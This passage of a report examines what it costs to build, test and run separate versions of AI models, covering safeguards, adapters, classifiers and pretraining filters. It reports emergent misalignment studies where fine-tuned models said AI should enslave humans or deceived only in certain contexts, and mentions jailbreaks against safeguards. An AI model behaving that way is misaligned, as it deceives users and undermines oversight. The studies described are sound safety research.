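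Perplexity first had experts identify about 300 subjects on which the model might be censored. According to eWeek, the company then collected prompts designed to produce censored answers and used Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software to train the model to answer more openly. TAAFT's *R1 1776*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, reports that Perplexity collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, along with valid reasoning to go with the answers. The reasoning matters because the model reasons before it replies.

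One prompt was about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 declined to make a financial prediction and reinforced China's claim to the island. The retrained version gave a financial analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

To measure the effect, Perplexity used more than 1,000 test examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how often a model evaded the question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity described the retrained model as fully "uncensored", and it performed on par with R1 on several tests of mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity chose and ran these tests itself, and the model may have lost ability in areas they didn't cover. But the results fit the idea that a developer can change what a model is willing to discuss without repeating the training that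 gave it its skills.

Perplexity's description doesn't include the cost of the computation, but DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1, needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens of pretraining. If each of the 40,000 examples contained 2,000 tokens, one pass through all 80 million tokens would take about 14 GPU-hours at that rate. Fine-tuning is less efficient, and Perplexity may have made several passes and discarded some attempts. Even with 100 times as many GPU-hours, the computation would cost less than $3,000 at $2 an hour. The experts who chose the subjects and the work of collecting prompts and good answers almost certainly cost more than the computation.

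## What it costs to test, run and maintain a separate version

Retraining a model may cost only a few thousand dollars, as it perhaps did for Perplexity, but the developer must also pay to test how the new version behaves, run it on expensive chips, operate its safeguards and check the people who want to use it. Most of this work has to be repeated for the next release. The total cost depends on whether the version is a configuration, an adapter or a full variant.

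| | Configuration | Adapter | Full variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs new tests | Safeguards and fallback | Behaviour with the adapter attached | Behaviour, and any skills the training may have changed |
| Extra memory | None | A small fraction of a copy | A whole copy |
| Spare capacity | Shared with the main version | Shared with the main version | Its own |
| Probes that read the model's internal activity | Shared | Need checking | Need checking, perhaps retraining |

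### Testing

The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and most of its results apply to both products. In the main automated search for bad behaviour, Anthropic had two investigator models run roughly 4,100 investigations, with each model covering about 2,100 scenarios. It also gave the model 250 attempts at Firefox exploits, 410 at Chrome's JavaScript engine and another 869 exploit tasks, with up to six hours for each. Anthropic ran all these tests on the weights without the extra safeguards, so it had to run them only once.

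Anthropic had to test the safeguards separately. It measured how many harmful requests the classifiers caught, how often they blocked harmless ones, and how well they withstood jailbreaks. It also compared the two versions with their safeguards on, running about 720 investigations on each, or 18 per cent as many as in the main search.

According to the same system card, the toolmaker Cursor found that Fable 5.1 cost an average of $3.53 per task on its coding tasks at medium effort. An investigation contains many conversations and needs a second model to conduct them, so $10 per investigation is a plausible guess. At that price, the main search would cost $41,000 and the smaller one $7,200 per version.

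Trials with people cost more than automated tests. For the June system card, Anthropic ran a biological trial with five teams of three, a chemical trial with ten chemists, and an exercise that paired six biologists with six specialists in using language models. That exercise gave the strongest evidence of any single test on whether the model could help with novel biological weapons, so a developer can't simply replace such trials with automated ones.

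Anthropic ran expert trials again in November, although version 5.2 was only an update. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections, quotes results from two scenarios, each with 16 participants who had up to 16 hours. If everyone used the full time, the participants worked a total of 512 hours. At $200 an hour, their time would cost about $102,000, not counting pay for the experts who graded the work.

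A developer doesn't have to repeat every test when a model's weights change. Anthropic applied the results of the June trials on the helpful-only version to the finished model. A developer can also use findings about a stronger model to assess a weaker one. Anthropic ruled out a dangerous level of automated research for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 partly because it had already done so for a more capable model. Mythos 5 was more capable than any model before it, so Anthropic had to assess directly whether it reached that level. In July, Anthropic again compared a new model, Opus 5, with a stronger one, Fable 5, when it judged the risk.

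The same reasoning works for some variants. If a developer has already tested a helpful-only version, it knows roughly what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and a variant that merely refuses less should be no more capable. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to be better at cybersecurity work. It also doesn't apply to behaviour, since retraining can make a model less honest or more reckless without making it more capable. So the developer might reasonably skip some expert trials for a variant, but it should repeat the whole search for bad behaviour.

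An adapter needs much the same testing while it is attached, but the operator can leave it off for other users, so the main model's test results still hold for them.

Changing a configuration can also require new tests. paddo points out that every successful break in Anthropic's September attack tests ran on the fallback model. Replacing the fallback therefore means testing Fable again, even if Fable's weights haven't changed.

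### Batching and memory

A model generates one token at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory for each token. With a single request, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chips are idle much of the time. If 50 users need their next token at the same moment, the chips can read the weights once and use them for all 50. This technique, called batching, is a large part of what makes these services affordable.

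The price customers pay for speed gives an idea of its value. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. One common way to increase speed is to run smaller batches, which costs more because fewer customers share each reading of the weights.

Requests can share a batch only if they use the same weights. Requests to Fable and Mythos could share one, with different software checking each request. A full variant has different weights, so its requests need separate batches and it needs its own copy in memory.

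Consider a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The weights fill about a terabyte. Sixteen accelerators (chips built for AI) with 80 gigabytes each hold 1.28 terabytes, which leaves some room for the KV cache, the intermediate results that the chips save for each conversation. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for its training, one copy that is always on costs

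16 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $280,000 a year.

Newer chips hold more and cost more, so the real figure could differ a good deal in either direction.

One copy is rarely enough, because a service also needs spare capacity. Suppose a copy can handle 50 requests at once and the specialists' version has 20 under way on average. If requests arrive independently, that number has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5, so allowing for two standard deviations above the average requires room for 29. One copy can handle that with much of its capacity idle, but the developer needs a second in case the first fails. The pair costs about $560,000 a year.

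Now suppose the specialists share weights with a public version that averages 5,000 requests at a time. The developer needs room for about 5,141 requests without them (5,000 + 2√5,000) and 5,162 with them. The extra room amounts to 0.4 of a copy, or about $114,000 a year. Running a separate version therefore costs five times as much for the same work. The gap would be wider if specialists often send requests at the same time, as security teams might on the day somebody publishes a serious flaw.

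A developer can reduce the cost of a variant by running it only during office hours, or by loading it only when customers need it and making them wait. But an agency that wants to run the model on its own isolated computers needs a separate copy, even if the weights are identical to everyone else's.

### Thousands of adapters on one copy

An adapter avoids most of this expense. For an input *x*, the adapted model has to compute *x*(*W* + *BA*). The developer could add *BA* to *W* in advance, but that makes a second full set of weights. Alternatively, the chips can compute

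*xW* + *xBA*,

which gives the same answer. The costly part, *xW*, is the same operation for every customer, so the chips can do it in one batch. They then do the small extra calculation, *xBA*, separately for each adapter.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on this principle. It keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the chip only those the current batch needs. On the chip, adapters and KV caches share one pool of memory divided into equal-sized pages, so loading and removing adapters and caches leaves few unusable gaps. While one batch runs, the system fetches the adapters that waiting requests will need next.

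The researchers compared S-LoRA with two other methods on a single 80-gigabyte chip, using small adapters and Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The figures are in requests per second.

| Number of adapters | S-LoRA | A merged copy for each adapter | Swapping adapters between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
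| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

Going from 5 adapters to 2,000 slowed S-LoRA by only 5.5 per cent, or about 10 per cent with a mixture of small and larger adapters. Speed levels off because the number of adapters in use at once depends on the batch size, not on how many are stored. The merged copies did badly because each one, like any full variant, needs memory for a complete set of weights. At two bytes per weight, five copies of Llama-7B take 70 of the 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving little for conversations.

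The advantage is smaller for a company with only two or three versions. On a model with 13 billion weights and two adapters, S-LoRA handled 4.49 requests per second, while merged copies handled 3.83. With a single adapter, merging was faster because it removes the extra calculation. These models are also much smaller than the one in the example above. The largest that Sheng and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights and ten adapters, spread over two or four chips, and the extra communication between chips added little overhead.

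Running 2,000 adapters may be cheap, but searching each one for bad behaviour, at $41,000 a search, would cost $82 million. A developer that offers that many has to test most of them lightly or rely on safeguards outside the weights.

### Classifiers and wrongly blocked requests

A configuration needs no weights of its own, but its classifiers use computing time on every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system that Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. It added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

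*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs far less computation. It has the same two stages as Fable's cyber safeguard, and its probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activity the model already produces. In one of the paper's examples, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage.

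| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers (the 2025 design) | 100 | 0.073 per cent |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038 per cent |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.036 per cent |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 per cent |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent extra computation on Opus 4 traffic. This is consistent with 3.5 per cent of 23.7, which is about 0.8.

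The saving in computation is well supported, but the 87 per cent drop in refusals reported in the same announcement is harder to accept. The announcement compares a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which is based on about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the 2025 design and got 0.073 per cent, which would make the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

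The computing overhead of classifiers affects the choice between a configuration and a variant, because the cost of classifiers grows with public traffic while the cost of a specialists' variant does not. Suppose a public service runs 100 copies of the trillion-weight model. At the 2025 rate, classifiers would use the equivalent of nearly 24 more copies, or $6.6 million a year. On computing cost alone, the developer would do better to train refusals into the public version and give the specialists a variant for $560,000. At 1 per cent, the classifiers would cost $280,000 and the configuration would be cheaper.

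A safeguard that uses a probe is tied to particular model weights. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the internal activity of the model it was to guard, and further training may change that activity. Fable and Mythos can use the same probe, but a developer should at least check it again for a variant or an adapter.

Blocking innocent requests also disrupts users' work, and even a low rate adds up in long tasks. If each of 200 requests in a programming job has an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being blocked, the job has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one block (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). If the rate per request is 0.38 per cent, that chance rises to 53 per cent. In practice, blocks cluster in certain kinds of work, so most jobs would have none and some would have several.

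A block can cost a company most when its own software calls Fable without a prepared fallback, because an unattended job may simply stop.

The 0.05 per cent figure also comes from classifiers that target only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable's classifiers cover a much wider range of requests. At the June launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus, so biologists had little reason to choose Fable. Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5 had, but still more than Opus 5 did. For security work that Fable blocked, Anthropic recommended Opus 5 with verified access, so some defenders had to use a less capable model while they waited for Mythos to be added to the programme.

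### Upkeep

Safeguards need maintenance between releases. On 1 July, three weeks after Fable 5 first went on sale, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic had added a classifier against the jailbreak that led to the export directive. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

Changing a model's safeguards can confuse paying customers. When Fable 5 returned in July, paddo recalls, many users were sure it had become less intelligent. An outside testing firm needed a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Support staff have to handle such complaints, which are hard to settle when two products use the same model with different safeguards.

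Vetting customers can easily cost more than the chips. As an illustration, if 1,000 organisations apply and each application takes four hours of staff time at $100 an hour, the developer spends $400,000, which is more than the price of an always-on copy. This cost depends on the customers and hardly at all on how the developer built the version. A developer can spread it across several models, as Anthropic's cyber programme now does by covering three models with one application process.

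Anthropic keeps records of Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. At about four bytes of text per token, a service that handled a trillion tokens a day would hold some 120 terabytes, a modest amount for a company this size. But Anthropic also needs people to run the system, because it promised to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. Customers whose own rules forbid suppliers from keeping their data can't use either version under these terms. The records let Anthropic look for attacks spread over many requests and find out which innocent requests its classifiers block.

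Much of this work has to be repeated for each new model. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos models in June, September and November, and OpenAI went through four generations of cyber models between April and November. Some of the paperwork carries over. For version 5.1, Anthropic updated its August argument about the risk of misaligned behaviour instead of writing a new one, and left several of the main claims unchanged. A developer can also have to keep older models running. In November, Anthropic still needed copies of Opus 4.8 as Fable's fallback for cyber requests, although Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were out. Other customers may also have been using those copies.

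### Whether a small group can have its own version

At these costs, developers might make separate versions only for large groups of customers. By the estimates above, two copies of a variant cost $560,000 a year. Three releases, each with a full search for bad behaviour and a set of expert trials, add about $430,000. The total is roughly $1 million before vetting and engineers' salaries, which could well exceed the rest. Shared among 100 organisations, that is $10,000 each, a negligible sum for a bank or a defence ministry but a significant one for an independent researcher.

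Mythos is a poor test of the claim because, although it went to a small group at first, it was a configuration and so added little to Anthropic's costs beyond vetting and some extra tests. OpenAI's cyber models are a better test, because OpenAI has retrained one for each generation since GPT-5.4, at first for only a limited group. Claude Gov, very probably also a variant, serves a single class of customer. Helpful-only versions have no customers, but laboratories make them because their own testers need them.

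So the claim is false as a general rule for the largest developers. But the existing versions don't prove that revenue from small groups covers the cost of serving them. OpenAI may want defenders to find flaws before attackers do, and a company may accept a loss on a government version to win other contracts. Outsiders also don't see the versions that a developer considered and dropped. The cases do fit a weaker claim, that a small group gets a full variant if it spends heavily or matters to the developer for some other reason, and otherwise gets a configuration, as Anthropic's biologists did.

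## How deep the difference between versions can go

A developer that wants a public version without one dangerous ability, but otherwise the same as the full version, faces two problems. Further training adjusts weights that the model uses for all its work, so it can change behaviour the developer meant to leave alone, such as the length of GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports. It can also leave the dangerous ability in place, because a model that has learned to refuse a request may still be able to carry it out.

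### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence of unwanted change comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

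According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another group, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. So a model can learn to write flawed code without becoming hostile, at least when the examples include an innocent reason for the flaws.

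An exploit written for an authorised tester has more in common with the educational examples than with a flaw hidden from a customer. This gives some reason to expect less damage from training cyber models on such exploits, but the tests are still necessary.

One explanation for the spread is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthens the villainous ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and weakened those linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting single features made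 aligned models misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. When they traced the features to a million web documents, they found stories about villains and domination.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the clear features that Vetter and colleagues report. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the same models misaligned and aligned again several times.

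Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varies a good deal from one test question to another. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, so a developer might use it to choose which questions to test first.

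### Ways to limit the spread

A developer can penalise a model for drifting from its old behaviour. Training then minimises

task error + *β* × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced misalignment, but that it also stopped the model from learning tasks that departed a lot from its habits. That is awkward for a variant whose purpose is to depart from the original. Mixing carefully selected safety examples into the new training data worked best in that comparison. It left the model able to learn the task, and the extra training cost grew in proportion to the number of examples.

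Another method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behaviour, such as "write insecure code", to the training examples. The model tends to tie the behaviour to that request, which the developer leaves out after training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, but the comparison of defences found only a modest reduction in a model with 7 billion weights.

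*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage between pretraining and post-training. This lowered misalignment on other subjects from 41 to 17 per cent after fine-tuning on risky advice, about as well as ordinary inoculation prompting did.

A low score after such a fix may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* finds that common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and retraining on harmless data afterwards, can leave bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the original training data. A cyber model that had learned to deceive users could pass ordinary tests and still deceive them during a security job. Testers of a variant should therefore repeat their general questions inside prompts that look like the specialist work.

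### One model that follows different rules

A developer can train a model once to follow whichever safety rules it receives, instead of retraining it for each group of customers. Jingyu Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024). The rules are written in ordinary language in the system prompt and describe what the model may and may not do. The model is trained on many such descriptions and learns to prefer helpful answers that follow the one it is given. An authorised customer can then change the model's behaviour by editing the rules. For example, a game studio might allow violent scenes, while a school forbids them. In the researchers' tests, the trained models followed such rules considerably better than models that received them in the prompt without this training.

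Unlike the insecure code, these training examples show that the same request deserves different answers under different rules. That may be why the model learns to connect permission with the rules instead of becoming more permissive everywhere. But the model has the skill under every set of rules, and anyone who can write the description of the rules in the prompt can unlock it. The developer would have to reserve that part of the prompt for approved customers, and a jailbreak might still get around this restriction.

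Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built a safety switch that does not depend on written rules. They inserted a marker into harmful passages of the pretraining text, so the model learned to predict the marker where harmful content was likely. At run time, the software can generate several continuations at once and drop those most likely to lead to the marker. An operator can turn this check on for the public and off for specialists without changing the model's weights. Together with the team's other pretraining measures, the check cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent.

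### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that was never trained on a subject has no knowledge of it to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data with dual-use biology removed. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised material.

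The filter had two steps. First, software searched the training documents for key terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A classifier then determined which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the web text and 9.4 per cent of the later material.

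Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost under $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The filtered models scored at chance level on biothreat questions that did not list possible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either. Filtering is therefore much harder to undo than the alternatives. However, the attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs roughly $70 at the same price, and a well-funded attacker could spend thousands of times as much.

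The main weakness of filtered models is that someone can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that the model could answer easily if given the summary of the right research paper. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defence survived an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

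This matters for commercial models, many of which can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the material anyway, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a company could use the weakness by giving trusted users a database of dual-use research and keeping everyone else out of it. Both versions would be the same model configured differently, but the public version, unlike Fable, would lack the knowledge.

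Removing whole documents also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects.

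Rathi and Radford suggest giving the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer would not need a second pretraining run, because it could train the missing material back in at the end. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. But a state could probably afford as much as a developer can, so filtering protects better against individuals and small groups than against states.

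Filtering worked better as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful in the prompt. *DETER* (2026) is more hopeful when it compares filtering with suppression, which trains a model away from predicting medical text. A large model might have room to keep its medical knowledge despite that training, so removing the text could become more important as models grow. But the experiments stop at about 1 billion weights. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their own pretraining data. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what the company had removed or how it had checked the result.

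### Knowledge in a removable part of the network

Filtering produces one version per pretraining run unless the developer adds the removed material back later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes training a single network so that a chosen kind of knowledge collects in one part of it. After each piece of training text, the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much to change each weight and in which direction. Ordinary training applies the whole list, while gradient routing blocks parts of it depending on what the text is about.

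*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter form called selective gradient masking, which divides the weights into a small removable set *F* and the rest, *R*.

| Training text | What happens to *F* | What happens to *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as dangerous | It learns | It stays as it was |
| Labelled as safe | The software sets it to zero for this step | It learns to do without *F* |
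| Unlabelled | It learns | It learns |

After training, the developer keeps *F* for trusted users and sets it to zero for the public. One training run therefore yields two versions.

Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. In each layer, *F* contained only 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another). Removing *F* reduced the model's performance on biology more than filtering did, for the same quality on other subjects. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

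The loss was also hard to reverse. The model needed 350 steps of training on biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as after the strictest filtering. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts a trained model's activity on a forbidden subject, failed after 50 steps.

Masking works well even when some text is mislabelled, which is unavoidable in a large collection. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forbidden subject and leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed *F*, the largest model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once *F* had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changed mostly *F*. Less Spanish leaked into *R* as the models grew from 8 to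 64 million weights, but these are tiny models, and the researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

With more removable parts, a single run can produce more than two versions. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer next to a core that is always on. The output of a layer is

core(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

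where *h* is the input, *E*ᵢ is the module for subject *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the customer may use that module and 0 if not. Four modules allow 16 combinations, as Fable 5's four classifiers do, but switching off a module takes most of an ability away instead of blocking it.

The researchers, mainly from AE Studio and Anthropic, tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp on a model with 800 million weights. The results closely matched those of separately filtered models. Producing five versions took five training runs with filtering but only one with modules. Customers could also use several modules together without losing quality, whereas adapters that each taught one subject interfered with each other when combined.

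Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. With a module switched off, the models did worse than an ordinary model on the missing subject, by a margin that grew with size, and stayed close to it on other subjects. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each, and the 5-billion model gave an odd result on the subject it was supposed to keep. The researchers also have not tested how post-training affects the separation, which is a serious gap because every commercial version goes through it.

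### Larger models

Some work from late 2026 uses larger models and includes a round of post-training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from finished open models, including Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights and Gemma 4 with 26 billion. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

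The researchers add eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that are more active on dangerous text than on ordinary text, and weaken the originals. In further training, the router learns to send dangerous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones. The researchers then remove the new experts, apply RMU, an unlearning method, to the remaining weights, and put the new experts back for post-training. Finally, they remove the new experts again to make the public version, while authorised users get the version that keeps them.

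The table gives the percentage of correct answers after post-training. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the tests of dangerous knowledge.

| Model and subject | Dangerous knowledge, full version | Dangerous knowledge, public version | General knowledge, full version | General knowledge, public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 81.7 | 42.8 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 78.6 | 55.0 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
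| Gemma 4, biology | 76.4 | 41.3 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 50.3 | 27.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 55.8 | 29.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 45.1 | 34.0 | 74.0 | 73.3 |

The public versions lose much of their dangerous knowledge but little general knowledge. They keep some dangerous knowledge, especially in biology, where the Intern-S2 model still answers more than half the questions. Removing the experts is only part of the method. In Qwen3.5, removing them left the biology score at 62.9 per cent before post-training, and the clean-up lowered it to 32.4 per cent. When the researchers put the experts back into the cleaned model, the score rose to 80.8 per cent, so most of the knowledge the public version lacks must be in the experts.

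This method's removal lasted better than that of competing methods. On Qwen3.5, the best competing method went from 44.1 per cent back up to 78.3 during post-training, while this one rose only from 32.4 to 42.8. However, the post-training data contained no life science. An attacker would deliberately choose biology texts, which is a much harder test.

Both groups of users lose some performance under this arrangement. The full versions scored 2.3 to 6 points lower on the dangerous subjects than the original models after the same post-training, so specialists get a slightly worse tool. The public loses harmless knowledge close to the forbidden subject, enough for a nursing student to notice. Before post-training, the public version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent on ordinary biology and health questions, against 85.8 per cent for a model that had only the clean-up. On all other subjects the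 two were within a point of each other.

### When to introduce safety measures

A developer that builds safety into pretraining also has to decide when to start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared several starting points by training models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of text. It used the measures from *Safety Pretraining*: rewriting harmful passages to explain the danger, adding examples of refusals, and inserting the marker for harmful content. One model got these measures from the beginning. Two others were trained only on safe text until the measures began, after 20 per cent of the training for one and 60 per cent for the other. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout.

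The best starting point depended on how the researchers ran the finished model. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. When the software also checked for the marker, starting at the beginning was generally better, probably because the model had more training in recognising harmful content. In a test with automatically generated jailbreaks, however, the later starts did better even with the marker check. None of the starting points clearly harmed general ability.

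Straight after pretraining, the model that read only safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary generation. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knew dangerous facts, while Sam and colleagues tested whether it would go along with a harmful request. A model can lack the facts and still be willing to try, so this result doesn't contradict the case for filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering need not make refusals harder to teach. After the same refusal training, their model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one. They think the model only had to notice that the subject was unfamiliar. Harmful requests in general are harder to recognise because they mostly use familiar words.

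A later start also makes a second version cheaper, because a developer whose safety measures begin 60 per cent of the way through training has to repeat only the remaining 40 per cent without them. The study does not settle the matter for commercial models, though, because its models were small and an earlier start also meant more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount alone cannot explain the results.

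### Why programming is hard to separate

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, about 19 times as many as the largest model in the experiments with removable experts and more than 130 times as many as the largest in the experiments with modules. Even if the methods work at that size, they may work much better against some dangers than others.

Much of the knowledge that worries biologists consists of particular facts and laboratory methods, which appear in a fairly small part of the world's text, so software can look for that text and remove it. Hacking depends much more on a general skill. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space meant for 20 characters without checking its length. A programmer repairing this flaw and an intruder exploiting it both have to see that a longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A developer can't remove that insight from a model without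 making the model worse at repairs. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

The cybersecurity results above do not contradict this. The researchers trained the cybersecurity module on about 40 million tokens of research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text. Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about security, and none of their general tests involved writing a program. A model could lose the contents of a security textbook and still read code well enough to find a flaw. Supplying knowledge in the prompt is also unusually easy in cybersecurity, because programmers routinely give a model the code and manuals it needs.

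Labeling the text to remove is also difficult. Rathi and Radford note that "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, depending on the context. Their classifier can use context, but it identifies text by subject, and a model may learn a skill from text about something else. For example, it could learn a good deal about breaking into programs from millions of ordinary bug reports, which no developer of a programming model would want to delete.

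Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and it fell behind Mythos 5 much more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. This suggests that a partial separation is possible. The last steps of an attack may be specialised enough to leave out of training, even if finding the flaw is not. Since Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, a better test would be to train two copies of one large model, leave exploit writing out of one copy's training, and compare how well both repair software.

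## How governments and courts treat the versions

Officials who restrict a model, buy one or make its developer publish a safety report have to decide which versions their rule covers. US export officials, military buyers, two American courts, the European Commission and the California legislature have each decided this differently, mostly because they were worried about different things.

### The export order on Fable and Mythos

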